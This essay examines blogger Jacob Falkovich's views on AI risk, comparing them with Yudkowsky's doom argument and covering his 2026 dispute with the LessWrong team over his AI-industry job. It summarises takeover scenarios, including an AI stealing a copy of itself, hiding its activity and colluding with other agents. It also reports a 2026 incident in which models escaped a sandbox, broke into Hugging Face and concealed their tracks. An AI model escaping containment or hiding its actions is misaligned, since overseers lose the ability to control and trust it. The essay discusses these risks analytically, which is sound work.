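# Jacob Falkovich's writing on AI risk at Putanumonit

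## Jacob Falkovich, his blog and its few posts on AI

Jacob Falkovich has written the blog Putanumonit ("put a num on it") since October 2015, mostly about dating, money, statistics and clear thinking. He came to blogging through the rationalists, the community around the online forum LessWrong, which studies how to reason well and has long discussed the risks of artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the community's best-known writer, argues that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone (the doom argument). Falkovich has written about AI only occasionally, though he has since taken a job as a writer at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company.

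An existential catastrophe is an event that kills all humans or permanently destroys humanity's prospects. A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that AI will cause one. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, gave a much-discussed figure of over 10% for human extinction within the next decade, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Such numbers are hard to compare. Hubinger's covers only extinction within ten years, while someone else's may have no deadline and include futures where people survive but permanently lose control of their fate. Axios adds that people inside a lab can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

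Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. Capabilities work makes AI systems able to do more, as opposed to making them safer. Falkovich's 2026 dispute with part of his old community is about capabilities work.

### From banking regulation to blogging

Falkovich took a degree in mathematics in Israel, went to business school and moved to New York in his twenties. He wrote in *Cult Writing*, a 2026 post on Putanumonit, that in 2015 he was working in banking regulation, stuck on a dead-end client project, and spent his days reading LessWrong and wishing he were a blogger. By about 2019 he was a product manager at a financial software company in New York. He explained in a question-and-answer thread with his readers that his team turned regulations into software that processed banks' data and sent the reports to the government. He also took side jobs, and within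 a year people had paid him to build financial models, write magazine articles and edit a dating profile.

The blog has much the same mixture. In *How to Choose a Goddess (Using a Spreadsheet)*, from March 2017, he argued that gut feeling isn't enough for life's hardest choices and that a chart with numbers helps. *Exponential Secretary*, from March 2019, drew on women he had dated to improve the solution to the "secretary problem", a classic puzzle about when to stop searching and accept the current candidate. Other posts cover debt, video games, the Super Bowl and how to spot a psychology result that won't replicate. The blog is small, with 1,167 email subscribers in July 2026.

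Falkovich jokes a lot. In the blog's "user manual", he advises readers that if they're not sure whether something he wrote is a joke, it is. The rule is useful when reading him on AI, because his jokes about it destroying the world aren't forecasts.

On his LessWrong profile, Falkovich says he helps run the forum's New York meetup, but in *Cult Writing* he wrote that he had been a "post rat" since 2019. The term is short for postrationalist, someone who came out of the rationalist community and keeps some distance from its methods or norms. His blog shows little sign of a break. He did begin a weekly series in February 2019 for Ribbonfarm, a site he now calls a post rat "writing cult". But that December he asked whether rationalist self-improvement works, and in October 2020 he praised rationalists for how well they had handled COVID. Putanumonit's listing shows that he was still filing posts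 under "rationality" in January 2023. The "post rat" remark also comes in a jokey list of excuses for not blogging every day. It is therefore decent evidence of how he likes to describe himself in 2026, weaker evidence that he broke with the rationalists in 2019, and no evidence about his views on AI.

### Where AI turns up

In July 2026, Putanumonit's sidebar listed two posts under "artificial intelligence", compared with 29 under rationality, 25 under love, 15 under money and 11 under sports. The counts for all 28 categories add up to 295 (a post can be in more than one), so AI accounts for under 1% of that total. Judging by their titles, none of the five posts on a "Best of Putanumonit" list is about AI.

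The category misses things, though. One 2018 interview has the tag "AI" and sits under "interview" instead. Going by content, these are the pieces that matter here:

- *Geoffrey Miller on Effective Altruism and Rationality* (June 13, 2018) is the first part of a long interview with an evolutionary psychologist. AI is one of three subjects in Putanumonit's summary of it, next to rationality and effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Miller's opinions in it are of course Miller's.
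- *Rules for Noobs* (September 10, 2021), on Putanumonit (2021), is about how people learn skills, and much of it analyzes successful tweets. One paragraph deals with GPT-3, the text-generating model from the company OpenAI, and ends in a prediction about GPT-4.
- *Action Ontologies, Computer Ontologies* appeared off the blog, in the journal of the forecasting site Metaculus, which released an audio version on May 9, 2022. It is an essay on how brains construct the world they perceive, and on why an AI might construct a different one.
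- Putanumonit's *Artificial Wordcels* (probably the first half of 2022) follows up the Metaculus essay. It compares the way babies learn concepts with the way GPT-3 learns from text, and it has far more on AI than *Rules for Noobs*. A "wordcel", in the sense he uses, strings together words that sort of fit but don't convey much.
- *Cult Writing* (May 26, 2026) announces a series on writing and AI capabilities. *Slop Readers* (May 28, 2026) and *By Chains or by Promises* (June 2, 2026) followed within a week.

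The date of *Artificial Wordcels* has to be inferred, but it predates ChatGPT, the OpenAI chatbot that brought this kind of system to the general public. In May 2024, Putanumonit's home page listed the post a few places after *Rules for Noobs* and well before a post of December 13, 2022. *Artificial Wordcels* also treats GPT-3 as the current model and speculates about what GPT-4 will be able to do.

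*Artificial Wordcels* is probably one of the two posts in the AI category. The 2026 posts may well be in the "human writing" category, which has three posts, the same number Falkovich published that year.

The blog also has an "alignment" category with two posts, but it is at least partly misleading for readers looking for his views on AI risk. One of the two, *Territory and the Maps* (September 23, 2018), is general philosophy. Falkovich summarizes it as separating properties of reality from properties of minds, in preparation for a "philosophy of everything". Its tags are "philosophy" and "rationality". The category's name is therefore not evidence that he was writing about AI alignment in 2018.

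Some of Falkovich's writing on AI is not on his blog. In a LessWrong comment on the history of factory safety, he argued that raising awareness of a problem, or appointing someone to deal with it, often makes things worse. He thought factory safety went better because the problem was solvable and the people able to solve it had a direct financial incentive to do so. He ended by asking how to apply this to AI safety.

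### Before and after ChatGPT

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 would have been the natural time for Falkovich to shift Putanumonit's focus to AI. He had made a similar shift at the start of the coronavirus pandemic. In *Seeing the Smoke*, published on February 27, 2020, he asked why everyone was waiting for permission to do something about the virus. He wrote about the pandemic again a month later and in October, and in April 2021 he wrote that he had discovered his writing might have had much more impact than he'd thought.

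Nothing similar happened with ChatGPT. His post of December 13, 2022 asked why women are hot. On January 4, 2023 came *UDASSA*, on a theory in anthropics, the study of what you should infer from the fact that you exist as an observer. The posts after that dealt with choosing a partner, a book on politics by the writer Tim Urban, the uselessness of impressiveness in dating, and the science of consciousness. This is the full record by month:

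| Period | Posts on Putanumonit |
|---|---|
| October 2015 to November 2021 | At least one every month |
| December 2021 | None |
| January to November 2022 | Posts in January, February, April, May, June and September |
| December 2022 to August 2023 | Posts in December, January, February, March, June and August |
| September 2023 to December 2024 | None |
| January 2025 | A notice that he was writing about dating at another site, secondperson.dating |
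| June 2025 | *Jacob Will Work For You*, a search for a job |
| July 2025 to April 2026 | None |
| May and June 2026 | Three posts, the last on June 2 |

When Putanumonit was three months further on, in September 2026, the post of June 2 was still the newest.

The dates don't fit well with the idea that the long gap in his posting was a reaction to ChatGPT. He had posted in 74 consecutive months when the run broke in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT came out, and he was already posting little by the autumn of 2022. He gave a more ordinary explanation at the start of *Artificial Wordcels*, where he told readers that he had a new baby daughter and no longer felt anxious at the end of a day when he'd accomplished little work. Later, the dating posts that had filled so much of Putanumonit had their own site. He was posting less about everything, so we can't infer much about AI in particular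 from the gap.

Falkovich was interested enough in AI to write about it before ChatGPT. The subjects he covered on Putanumonit did not visibly change after its release, and AI became a declared theme there only in May 2026, once he was working in the industry. The blog is an incomplete record of his interest, since he could also have discussed AI on Twitter, on LessWrong or at his meetup, or thought about it without posting. In *Cult Writing* he wrote that he thinks about writing and AI capabilities "every single day", but the blog got only three posts that year.

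Falkovich's answers to readers show why the record is a much worse guide to his beliefs. In the thread where he described his job, someone asked him to name the biggest problem. (Parts of the thread date from 2019.) He first said it was the heat death of the universe, then answered more seriously that the biggest problem people can do something about is preventing humanity's extinction in the next century. Someone else asked how likely he thought humanity was to survive until the end of the century. He said he would bet on the basis of 90%, though emotionally he lived as if it were 98%.

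Falkovich's 90% isn't a p(doom), because it covers every way that humanity might die out and leaves out catastrophes that people survive. He didn't break it down, so AI's share of the remaining 10% could be anything from nothing to nearly all of it. He called extinction the biggest problem within human reach but filed 25 posts under love and two under AI, so he didn't choose his subjects by ranking the world's dangers. He might have filed just as few posts under AI whether he thought it was nearly harmless or agreed with Yudkowsky and felt he had nothing to add.

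In his answer about extinction, he also said that he hoped to contribute his bit "by increasing wisdom". The 29 posts on rationality might therefore count as his work on the problem, whether or not any of them mentions AI.

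## What Falkovich has said about AI catastrophe, compared with Yudkowsky's argument

Falkovich made his clearest statement about AI risk in *AI: a Reason to Worry, and to Donate*, published on Putanumonit in December 2017, half a year before the Miller interview. He described a looming disaster "with a decent chance of wiping out humanity" and asked readers to join him in giving money to alignment research. He filed the post under effective altruism, not with the two posts in the AI category. In his one-line summary on Putanumonit, he calls misaligned AI "an existential threat to humanity".

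So in 2017 he agreed with Yudkowsky that AI could kill everyone, but "a decent chance" is much less confident than Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky once told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI, according to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of Yudkowsky's latest book.

### The doom argument in five premises

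Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and wrote the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with its president, Nate Soares. He was also one of six authors of a shorter introduction, *The Problem*, which came out on LessWrong a month earlier. The argument in the two texts has roughly these premises:

1. AI will far surpass humans. Once computers can do a task at all, they usually go well past people. In Go, as Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Problem*, AI took a year to get from never winning a match against the worst human professionals to never losing one against the best.
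2. Present methods can't reliably give an AI the aims its makers want. Engineers don't write a language model's behavior line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from the numbers what the system will do in a new situation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favored survival and reproduction and produced people who crave ice cream.
3. An AI with other aims would take control. It could think much faster than people, copy itself in minutes and find strategies that no human could anticipate, and it would see little use in keeping humans around.
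4. Nobody could correct the first failure. An AI weak enough to test safely differs from one strong enough to kill everyone, so a safety method could pass every test and then fail the first time it really mattered.
5. Developers will not stop in time. Companies have strong profit incentives to build superhuman AI, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that public alarm would change much.

The premise about developers is a prediction that Yudkowsky hopes to keep from coming true. Bensinger and colleagues think a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty to monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence.

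### Superhuman AI and how much warning people would get

In 2017 Falkovich wrote on Putanumonit as though superhuman AI was on its way. He said nobody knew how far off it was, and people would probably go on thinking it was decades away "until the last year or two". He also argued that scientific results build on one another, so scientists who need 50 years to solve a problem usually can't solve it in five with ten times the budget. It therefore makes sense to fund alignment research before anyone knows the deadline.

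This argument is much easier to accept than Yudkowsky's because it holds even if superhuman AI is probably far away or will probably turn out fine, as long as the chance of disaster isn't negligible and the research would help.

Falkovich did less than Yudkowsky to show that the danger was real. He linked to other people's explanations, saying he didn't want to get in their way, and kept to what he called the only thing he knew in life, "opinion distribution curves". He argued that the smarter opinions sit near the middle on climate change but toward the worried end on AI. He named Elon Musk, Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and computer scientists from Alan Turing to Stuart Russell as people who had become more worried after thinking seriously about AI.

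A reader accused Falkovich of cherry-picking and pointed out that many people who knew more about AI than either of them were less alarmed. Falkovich challenged the reader to name one popular position at the worried end that was easy to refute. He also said that thinking people should learn about an issue before looking at popular opinion. The reader had the better case. A list of eminent people who are worried shows that worry is respectable, but to learn much about the odds of catastrophe, you'd also need to count the experts who had looked into it and stayed calm. Starting with an opinion curve also fits poorly with Falkovich's advice to study an issue before looking at popular opinion.

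His argument that the problem was neglected was stronger. By his figures, the world was spending 0.00001% of its GDP on it, or 3% of what Americans spent on Halloween costumes for their pets. When the same reader said that a $500 donation would do little for AI safety, Falkovich answered that it would be 1/20,000 of the field's annual budget, whereas the same sum would be a billionth of the economic effort going into climate change. These figures show how little money alignment research received, but not whether the research would succeed.

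A critic can grant that AI will surpass humans at thinking and still doubt how much that would let it do in the physical world. Go has fixed rules, and a program can play itself millions of times. In mathematics, a computer can check a finished proof. But biology and engineering also need experiments, which take time. Kraus accepts that a superhuman AI could speed up research a lot, but doubts that it could easily invent the microscopic self-replicating factories in Yudkowsky and Soares's story of a takeover by a fictional AI named Sable.

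### Giving an AI the right aims

The difficulty of giving an AI human aims comes up in Putanumonit's *Geoffrey Miller on Effective Altruism and Rationality* (2018). Falkovich and his friend Brian published their questions to Miller as "ours" without saying who asked which, so it isn't safe to credit any of them to Falkovich alone.

One of the two told Miller about a growing worry. Early alignment researchers had talked about finding the "utility function" (a rule that scores every possible outcome by how good it is) that humans maximize or would want to maximize. The questioner thought no such function exists. Evolution shaped people to pass on their genes, but people don't explicitly pursue that. They have an assortment of desires that depend on their abilities and surroundings and aren't written down anywhere, even in the brain. The questioner therefore asked whether it makes sense to imagine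 an AI, with quite different abilities and surroundings, having stable "human" values.

Miller largely agreed. He said human motivation doesn't work through a master utility function, and he couldn't imagine how anyone would build one into a truly general AI or protect it from drift, learning and damage. He had visited MIRI six months earlier and thought its researchers were still working as if the right utility function would solve the problem. The interviewers asked what research could help instead, "Or are we just screwed?" Miller talked mostly about force, and said part of him wanted an equivalent of SEAL Team Six, the US Navy commando unit, to shut down anyone who got close to human-level general AI. He called for institutions like those that deal with nuclear proliferation, because he didn't expect informal norms to restrain a Chinese group.

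Falkovich added two bracketed comments to the transcript, one about eating meat and one about signaling, but none to the part about AI. Six months earlier he had been "reasonably certain" that MIRI was doing important work, and had given it over $5,000 to match more than $35,000 in donations from his readers. The interview doesn't show whether Miller changed Falkovich's mind.

The interviewers' worry also differs from Yudkowsky's. They doubted that "human values" is a well-defined target. Yudkowsky has set a much lower standard, and would count alignment as solved if a very powerful AI could do its job and leave any survivors at all. He thinks present methods can't reliably achieve even that. If the interviewers were right, it would weaken the more ambitious plans for a benevolent AI but add little to the argument that AI will cause a catastrophe. A perfect account of what humans want wouldn't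 answer Yudkowsky, because engineers would still need a way to make an AI pursue it.

Kraus has two good replies to Yudkowsky. The first is that AI training isn't much like evolution, because no engineer oversaw evolution, paused it to check progress, tried clever test cases and made changes. The second is that AI systems could help with alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to find the solution by itself would already be too dangerous to trust, and that humans can't tell right solutions from wrong ones. Kraus finds it hard to rule out a middle stage in which AI is clever enough to be useful and still safe enough to use. The disagreement is about whether that stage exists and lasts long enough, and nobody has shown that it doesn't.

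### Takeover, second chances and stopping

Falkovich wrote that AI might wipe out humanity, but he never described how. The closest thing to a scenario in his 2017 post comes from Clark Gaebel, a reader who gave $12,000. Gaebel suggested spending 30 quiet seconds trying to design a superintelligence that makes as many paperclips as possible and isn't dangerous.

Falkovich gave no p(doom) in his pieces on AI risk up to 2025, and his posts from December 2022 to August 2023 were on other subjects. His 90% bet on humanity surviving the century is hard to reconcile with near-certain doom from AI, unless he expected superhuman AI to arrive after 2100 or never.

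Those pieces also don't address how an AI would take control, whether anyone could correct a first failure, or whether developers would stop in time. Falkovich wrote in 2017 that a "non-suicidal civilization" would deal with such risks collectively, for example through a government-funded "AI safety Manhattan project". He was calling for more research, while Yudkowsky now calls for a halt. In the comments, Falkovich asked where the thousands of geeks were who wanted to lock up all computer scientists just in case. He wrote that once they turned up, he would start to worry that the pendulum had swung too far, and added, "And humanity will be much safer." He was joking, so the comment is poor evidence that he supports a ban.

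The main objection to the takeover argument is that intelligence isn't the same as power. Sable has to steal a copy of itself, get into biology labs and hide what it is doing. Kraus notes that people could make each of these harder with better security and with cheap AI monitors that read everything a system writes. There might also be billions of other capable AI agents whose goals don't include one system winning. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humans wouldn't know how to keep those agents on their side either, and that the agents could collude. Much of the objection therefore depends on alignment going at least fairly well.

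The claim that nobody gets a second chance depends on a sharp break between AI that people can study safely and AI that can kill them. If abilities grow gradually, engineers can use each generation to make the next one safer. Kraus reasonably says that a sharp break is far from certain, but gradual growth doesn't guarantee that safety work will keep up.

Kraus also doubts that the world would develop superhuman AI without responding to the danger, because job losses, scams or a terrorist attack could frighten governments into acting first. The Sable story has no meaningful AI regulations, and its developers do no real safety testing, which Kraus already found unrealistic in 2025.

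### What made factories safe

The LessWrong comment on factory safety is the one place where Falkovich offers a general model of how dangerous things become safe. He was skeptical of the usual remedies. Raising awareness can give activists a moral license to do nothing practical, and it can turn a problem into a party issue. His example was a campaign for HPV vaccines in Texas that, he wrote, lowered the number of teenage girls who got the vaccine, because the vaccine had become a sign of support for the Democrats. An official appointed to deal with a problem has a livelihood that depends on the problem continuing. (His own 2017 post did some awareness-raising, and he said in it that spreading the word was important.)

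Falkovich attributed safer factories to two conditions, a solvable problem and a financial incentive for the people able to solve it. He didn't apply these conditions to AI, so any conclusions we draw by doing so are our own.

The first condition is that the problem can be solved. Developers can solve many AI problems by trial and error. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, its makers can see the failures, change something and count again. This works for superhuman AI only if survivable failures come first. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think humanity can solve the problem with anything like its current knowledge and skill. The blogger Jeff Kaufman, writing as jefftk (2026) in *Why I'm Scared About AI*, is less certain of failure. He compares the AI companies to people building an airplane while it speeds toward the rim of a canyon with everyone strapped in. They might finish it in time, but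 he wants them to brake. The first condition may or may not hold, and that could depend on how much time the companies get.

The financial condition holds in part. AI companies lose customers and break laws if their products misbehave, so they have good reason to fix faults that customers or regulators notice. They have less financial reason to prevent extinction, because a company that races ahead keeps much of the profit if things go well, while everyone shares the loss if they don't, and no court can collect damages afterward. Economists call such a cost to others an externality. In the comments on his 2017 post, Falkovich supported a carbon tax equal to the full cost that emissions impose on others, as "basic Econ 101". A similar charge on AI developers would have to come before the disaster, and someone would have to price a risk that experts can't agree on.

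It is easier to make developers pay for smaller accidents. In the summer of 2026, as jefftk recounts, OpenAI's models broke out of an environment meant to keep them off the internet, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to hide their tracks. Nobody was hurt, but their developers weren't watching closely enough to notice. A large fine for an incident like that would give developers a reason to monitor their systems better. I expect this to work well against accidents of that size. It would help against a takeover only if the same precautions still work on much stronger systems, which Yudkowsky denies.

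### Early warnings and *Seeing the Smoke*

Falkovich wrote most directly about how people should treat early warnings of disaster in *Seeing the Smoke* (2020), where he complained that everyone was waiting for permission to act on the coronavirus. Raemon, who curated the essay on LessWrong, took from it that readers had "social permission to worry" if they thought worrying was appropriate. Falkovich had acted on his own worry by selling 10% of his stocks on February 17, ten days before he published the essay.

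In the comments, he explained why he expected large economic damage even if most people recovered. He wrote that businesses can cope with 2% of their staff being out with flu, but not with 20% sick and the other 80% in quarantine, and that each business that shuts down leaves others without parts.

In a later LessWrong review, DirectedEvolution checked how early the warning was. The US stock market fell 32% from its February peak, so the sale was well timed. The essay was roughly in step with that week's New York Times, which was already reporting in many articles that a pandemic was coming. DirectedEvolution thought the essay mattered more as a message to the rationalists about what they should be doing.

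Another commenter, Sammy Martin, made the comparison with AI in that discussion, and could imagine facing a similar one-in-five chance of a dangerously fast AI takeoff a few months ahead. Falkovich's comment there was about the economy. He later linked to both the COVID essay and the 2017 AI post from *Thinking is Hard (for Humans)* (2026), an essay on what thinking is and why it has a bad reputation. *Seeing the Smoke* is good evidence that he wants people to act on a warning before it becomes respectable, but it contains no estimate of how dangerous AI is.

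## The 2026 dispute over working on AI capabilities

In 2017 Falkovich was raising money for alignment research. By spring 2026 he was working at Thinking Machines Lab, and the people who run LessWrong had turned down his help because he worked there. He described this in *Cult Writing*, on Putanumonit.

### The job and the refusal

Falkovich got the job through his blog. When he advertised for work in 2025, he suggested that an employer might infer from his posts that he was suited to product or operations work. Thinking Machines Lab instead hired him as a writer, he wrote, because of the writing itself. He seems to help with the company's technical posts, since he later described working on a startup's post with a group of colleagues.

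Inkhaven, where he wanted to volunteer, is a residency for bloggers run by Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong. Lightcone announced in *The Inkhaven Residency* that about 30 people would each publish a post every day for 30 days at the first residency, in November 2025, with feedback from established writers such as Scott Alexander and Gwern. A second group followed in April 2026.

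Falkovich, who felt he owed the community a debt, offered to review residents' blogs, share tips and describe his odd career path. By his account, the LessWrong team told him they weren't interested in working with someone employed by an "AI capabilities company". He suggested that they write down which capabilities they meant, and got no response.

This is only Falkovich's side of the dispute. He quoted three words of the refusal and paraphrased the rest, so we can't tell whether the team was applying a standing rule or making a decision about him. The team doesn't appear to have published its own account, and in July 2026 the comments under his Putanumonit post included no reply from it. Lightcone's announcement of the first Inkhaven had no rule about where residents or mentors could work.

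### Falkovich's objection

He objected that every technology company is trying to make some AI more capable at something. He left readers to infer that a rule against such companies would exclude the whole industry, which presumably isn't what the team wants. So the team must have some narrower set of dangerous capabilities in mind. He wanted them to write it down and say whether the work at Thinking Machines was "particularly villainous".

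The first step of his argument is weaker than it looks. A bank that improves its chatbot's answers about overdrafts is making an AI more capable at something, but it isn't making the underlying model better at reasoning or programming. Far fewer companies train general-purpose models and try to improve their abilities in general, and "AI capabilities company" is a natural name for those. Some companies will be hard to classify, but there are still clear cases.

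Lightcone used almost the same phrase in its December 2025 fundraising appeal, which calls OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepMind and xAI the "biggest AI capability companies". Thinking Machines isn't on the list, but the list covers only the biggest companies, so the omission doesn't show that Lightcone would exclude it from the category.

Falkovich also didn't tell his readers what Thinking Machines was developing. He was in a much better position to describe it than the LessWrong team, though he may not have been free to. Without a description, readers can't answer his question about his employer either.

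### Why the team might refuse anyway

Several people have published arguments that support a refusal like this one. None of them was writing about Falkovich, and some have no connection to the LessWrong team.

One argument is that an insight about how to make AI systems more capable can help anyone who learns of it, including people who take no precautions, so it matters less whether the company that found it had a harmless use in mind. Conjecture, an alignment company, adopted a policy for handling information that could speed up the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can).

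A writer is unlikely to discover such insights, but an AI company needs more than researchers. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt objected to the career-advice group 80,000 Hours listing jobs that help AI labs grow commercially, including IT support. A good writer may well be more useful to a company than someone in IT support, because good posts can attract customers and recruits.

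Staff can also lend a company legitimacy. Falkovich had offered to tell residents about his career, which had led to what he called "an awesome job" in the AI industry. He would have spoken as a mentor at a residency run by an organization that had helped launch Yudkowsky and Soares's book. If you think the industry may kill everyone, it is a bad idea to host a talk that makes working in it look attractive, even if the speaker's own work is harmless.

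Finally, a broad rule is easier to keep than a policy of judging case by case, which would require the team to find out what each company was doing and give applicants reason to describe their own work favorably. kave, who works at Lightcone, made a related point about pledges to give money to "safety causes". Such a pledge "doesn't constrain the impact at all", kave argued, because the money could still fund work that accelerates capabilities. An employee's promise to work only on harmless projects has a similar weakness, since the company can spend the money those projects earn on something else.

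Lightcone also depends on donors, and needed about $2 million from them to keep going through 2026. In *Reasons against donating to Lightcone Infrastructure* (2025), former donor Mikhail Samin complained that the organization was willing to provide value to AI companies. Lightcone's conference venue had hosted an event with OpenAI's Sam Altman as a speaker, and Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, had said AI companies could recruit there, perhaps at a higher price. Samin wrote in the post, which he later retitled *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure*, that some of his friends regretted their donations when they heard this. Donors like these could easily check whether Lightcone was keeping to a simple rule.

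### What counts against the refusal

Habryka's reply to Samin is the closest thing to a published LessWrong policy on dealing with AI companies, and it does not ban such dealings. He said many of Samin's claims were false but agreed that this one was "technically true". He wrote that the important question was how large the surcharge would be. He thought it might be three or four times the usual cost of hosting such an event, or more, and that at a high enough price the company would almost certainly lose more than it gained. A commenter replied that a company willing to pay must at least believe it was gaining more than it lost.

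It is odd that the team was willing to rent an AI company a place to recruit but turned down free help from an AI company's writer. The team may have seen a company renting a hall as just a customer, but a mentor as someone they had chosen for residents to learn from. If that was the worry, though, they could have accepted Falkovich's feedback on people's drafts and skipped the talk about his career.

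The refusal also fits poorly with how Lightcone Infrastructure measures its own success. In the fundraising appeal, it says that ideas from LessWrong have heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies, and it counts this as evidence of its impact. People who want to influence an industry usually benefit from talking to those who work in it. A visiting writer might share some of the residents' worries at work. He might also make the residents more comfortable with the industry, and it's hard to know which effect would be larger.

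Conjecture's policy shows a difficulty with judging people by their employer. The company expected some of its own staff to end up working on hazardous projects, because alignment research can produce insights into making AI more capable. Someone at an alignment company could therefore advance capabilities more than a writer at a capabilities company.

Falkovich's complaint about the missing list is harder to answer. If the team wants to discourage people from taking these jobs, people need to know about the rule before they accept one, and he seems to have found out afterward. The team could have stated the rule in one sentence without ranking any capabilities by danger, for example by saying that it won't work with employees of companies that train general-purpose models. The team was entitled to turn down a volunteer, but it would have done better to answer him.

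### Three kinds of capabilities work

A rule about companies would still not explain what makes some capabilities more dangerous than others, which is Falkovich's other question. Three cases help answer it.

The first is his own hope. In *Cult Writing* he said that if he had any good ideas he would tell everyone at work and see whether they could train a model that's "great at coaching people to write well". Good writing has no answer key, so a company that learned to train a model to recognize it might be able to use the same method for other work that is hard to grade, such as management or planning research. A coach that could predict what keeps people reading would also be quite useful for persuasion. I wouldn't put a writing coach on a list of dangerous capabilities, but I might include the training method if it worked well for other kinds of work.

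A service for customizing models is harder to judge. Customers train an existing model further on their own data, so they choose the new capability. One might teach the model to sort insurance claims, while another might train away its refusals to help with crimes. Safety researchers also need this kind of tool, for example to give a model a known fault and test whether their methods can detect it. The danger depends mostly on how powerful the original model is, what the provider allows, and how well the provider checks.

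An AI that does AI research is the clearest case for concern. It could speed up work on every other capability, including ones that nobody would have approved separately, and leave people less time to check whether each new system is safe. Anyone who accepts the doom argument should want it on the list. But it might also do alignment research, so much depends on whether it speeds up safety work more than other work.

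So it is possible to say which capabilities are more dangerous, as Falkovich asked. But one company can do all three kinds of work and use the income from the first two to pay for the third. In that case, an employee who only coaches writers would indirectly help the AI research. This is a good reason to consider the employer as well as the job, but it applies to Thinking Machines only if the company does, or plans to do, the more dangerous kind of work.

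### The joke about blowing up the world

Falkovich called banking regulation an industry so boring that it "blows up the world economy every couple of decades just to feel something". He then wrote that his blog had got him a job in an industry so exciting that "we're definitely not going to blow the world up".

The joke depends on readers knowing that some people expect AI to do that. "Definitely not" is obviously ironic, but we can't infer from it how likely he thinks a catastrophe is. Someone with a p(doom) of 50% or someone who finds the worry silly could have made the same joke.

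He wrote most of the post in the same tone, calling Inkhaven a cult with a "glorious leader" and joking that the LessWrong team perhaps didn't reply because they were "short on writers". Words like "doomy" and "villainous" make the team's concern sound a little childish. The jokes are good, but they also let him skip the question a worried reader would most want to ask. The post doesn't explain why someone who was so worried in 2017 is comfortable working in the industry now, though he may have a perfectly good answer.

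Falkovich was open about his conflict of interest, joking that he was expected to say his ideas about AI and writing weren't his employer's, "except my employer pays me to have ideas about AI and writing".

### *Slop Readers* and *By Chains or by Promises*

Falkovich presented his new series as a response to the team's silence, but the next two posts are mostly about writing and don't return to the question of which capabilities are dangerous.

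In *Slop Readers* (2026), Falkovich argues that AI prose is bad because the AI has nothing it wants to tell the reader. He blames the training. The people who graded early models' writing rewarded paragraphs for sounding literary, not for changing anyone's mind, and now models grade other models. He accepts that a language model "wants" a good grade, in the loose sense in which a river wants the sea. But he writes that the substance of good writing comes from volition, which "for now, is all human".

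This doesn't answer Yudkowsky, whose argument depends on an AI that pursues aims of its own. Falkovich is writing about having something to say, and a system can pursue a goal very effectively without that. His account of the training even fits one of Yudkowsky's premises, though Falkovich doesn't draw that connection himself. The developers presumably wanted good writing and got a system that was good at pleasing graders, which is a small and harmless example of training that produces something they didn't intend.

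In the post, Falkovich also jokes about an imaginary reader who sees no point in practicing writing because AGI will surpass every human at it on August 8, 2027. "Stop it, that's cope", he answers, telling the reader that they have outsourced their thinking, at the very least to Scott Alexander, who still thinks and writes every day. Alexander worked on *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the arrival of very powerful AI. Falkovich is making fun of people who use someone else's forecast as an excuse. He gives no date of his own, so the joke isn't evidence that he expects AGI to come later.

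Falkovich still thought well of LessWrong's writers after his quarrel with the forum's team. Two days after *Cult Writing*, he praised rationalists for having "no taste", which he thinks makes them engage with what a writer is actually saying.

Putanumonit's *By Chains or by Promises* (2026) is about writing for online readers and has even less to do with risk. Falkovich's colleagues with PhDs had deleted about two thirds of a draft because a hostile reviewer might have nitpicked it. He thinks this was a mistake for online writing, where readers can close the tab, whereas an academic reviewer has to finish. He advises writers to imagine online readers asking at every turn why they are reading, and to keep giving them a reason to go on.

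He considers language models "the perfect captive reader" because they never get bored or confused, and he thinks they can't yet simulate a reader who does. If he is right, this is an obstacle to the writing coach he hopes to build, since a coach needs to notice where a reader would give up.
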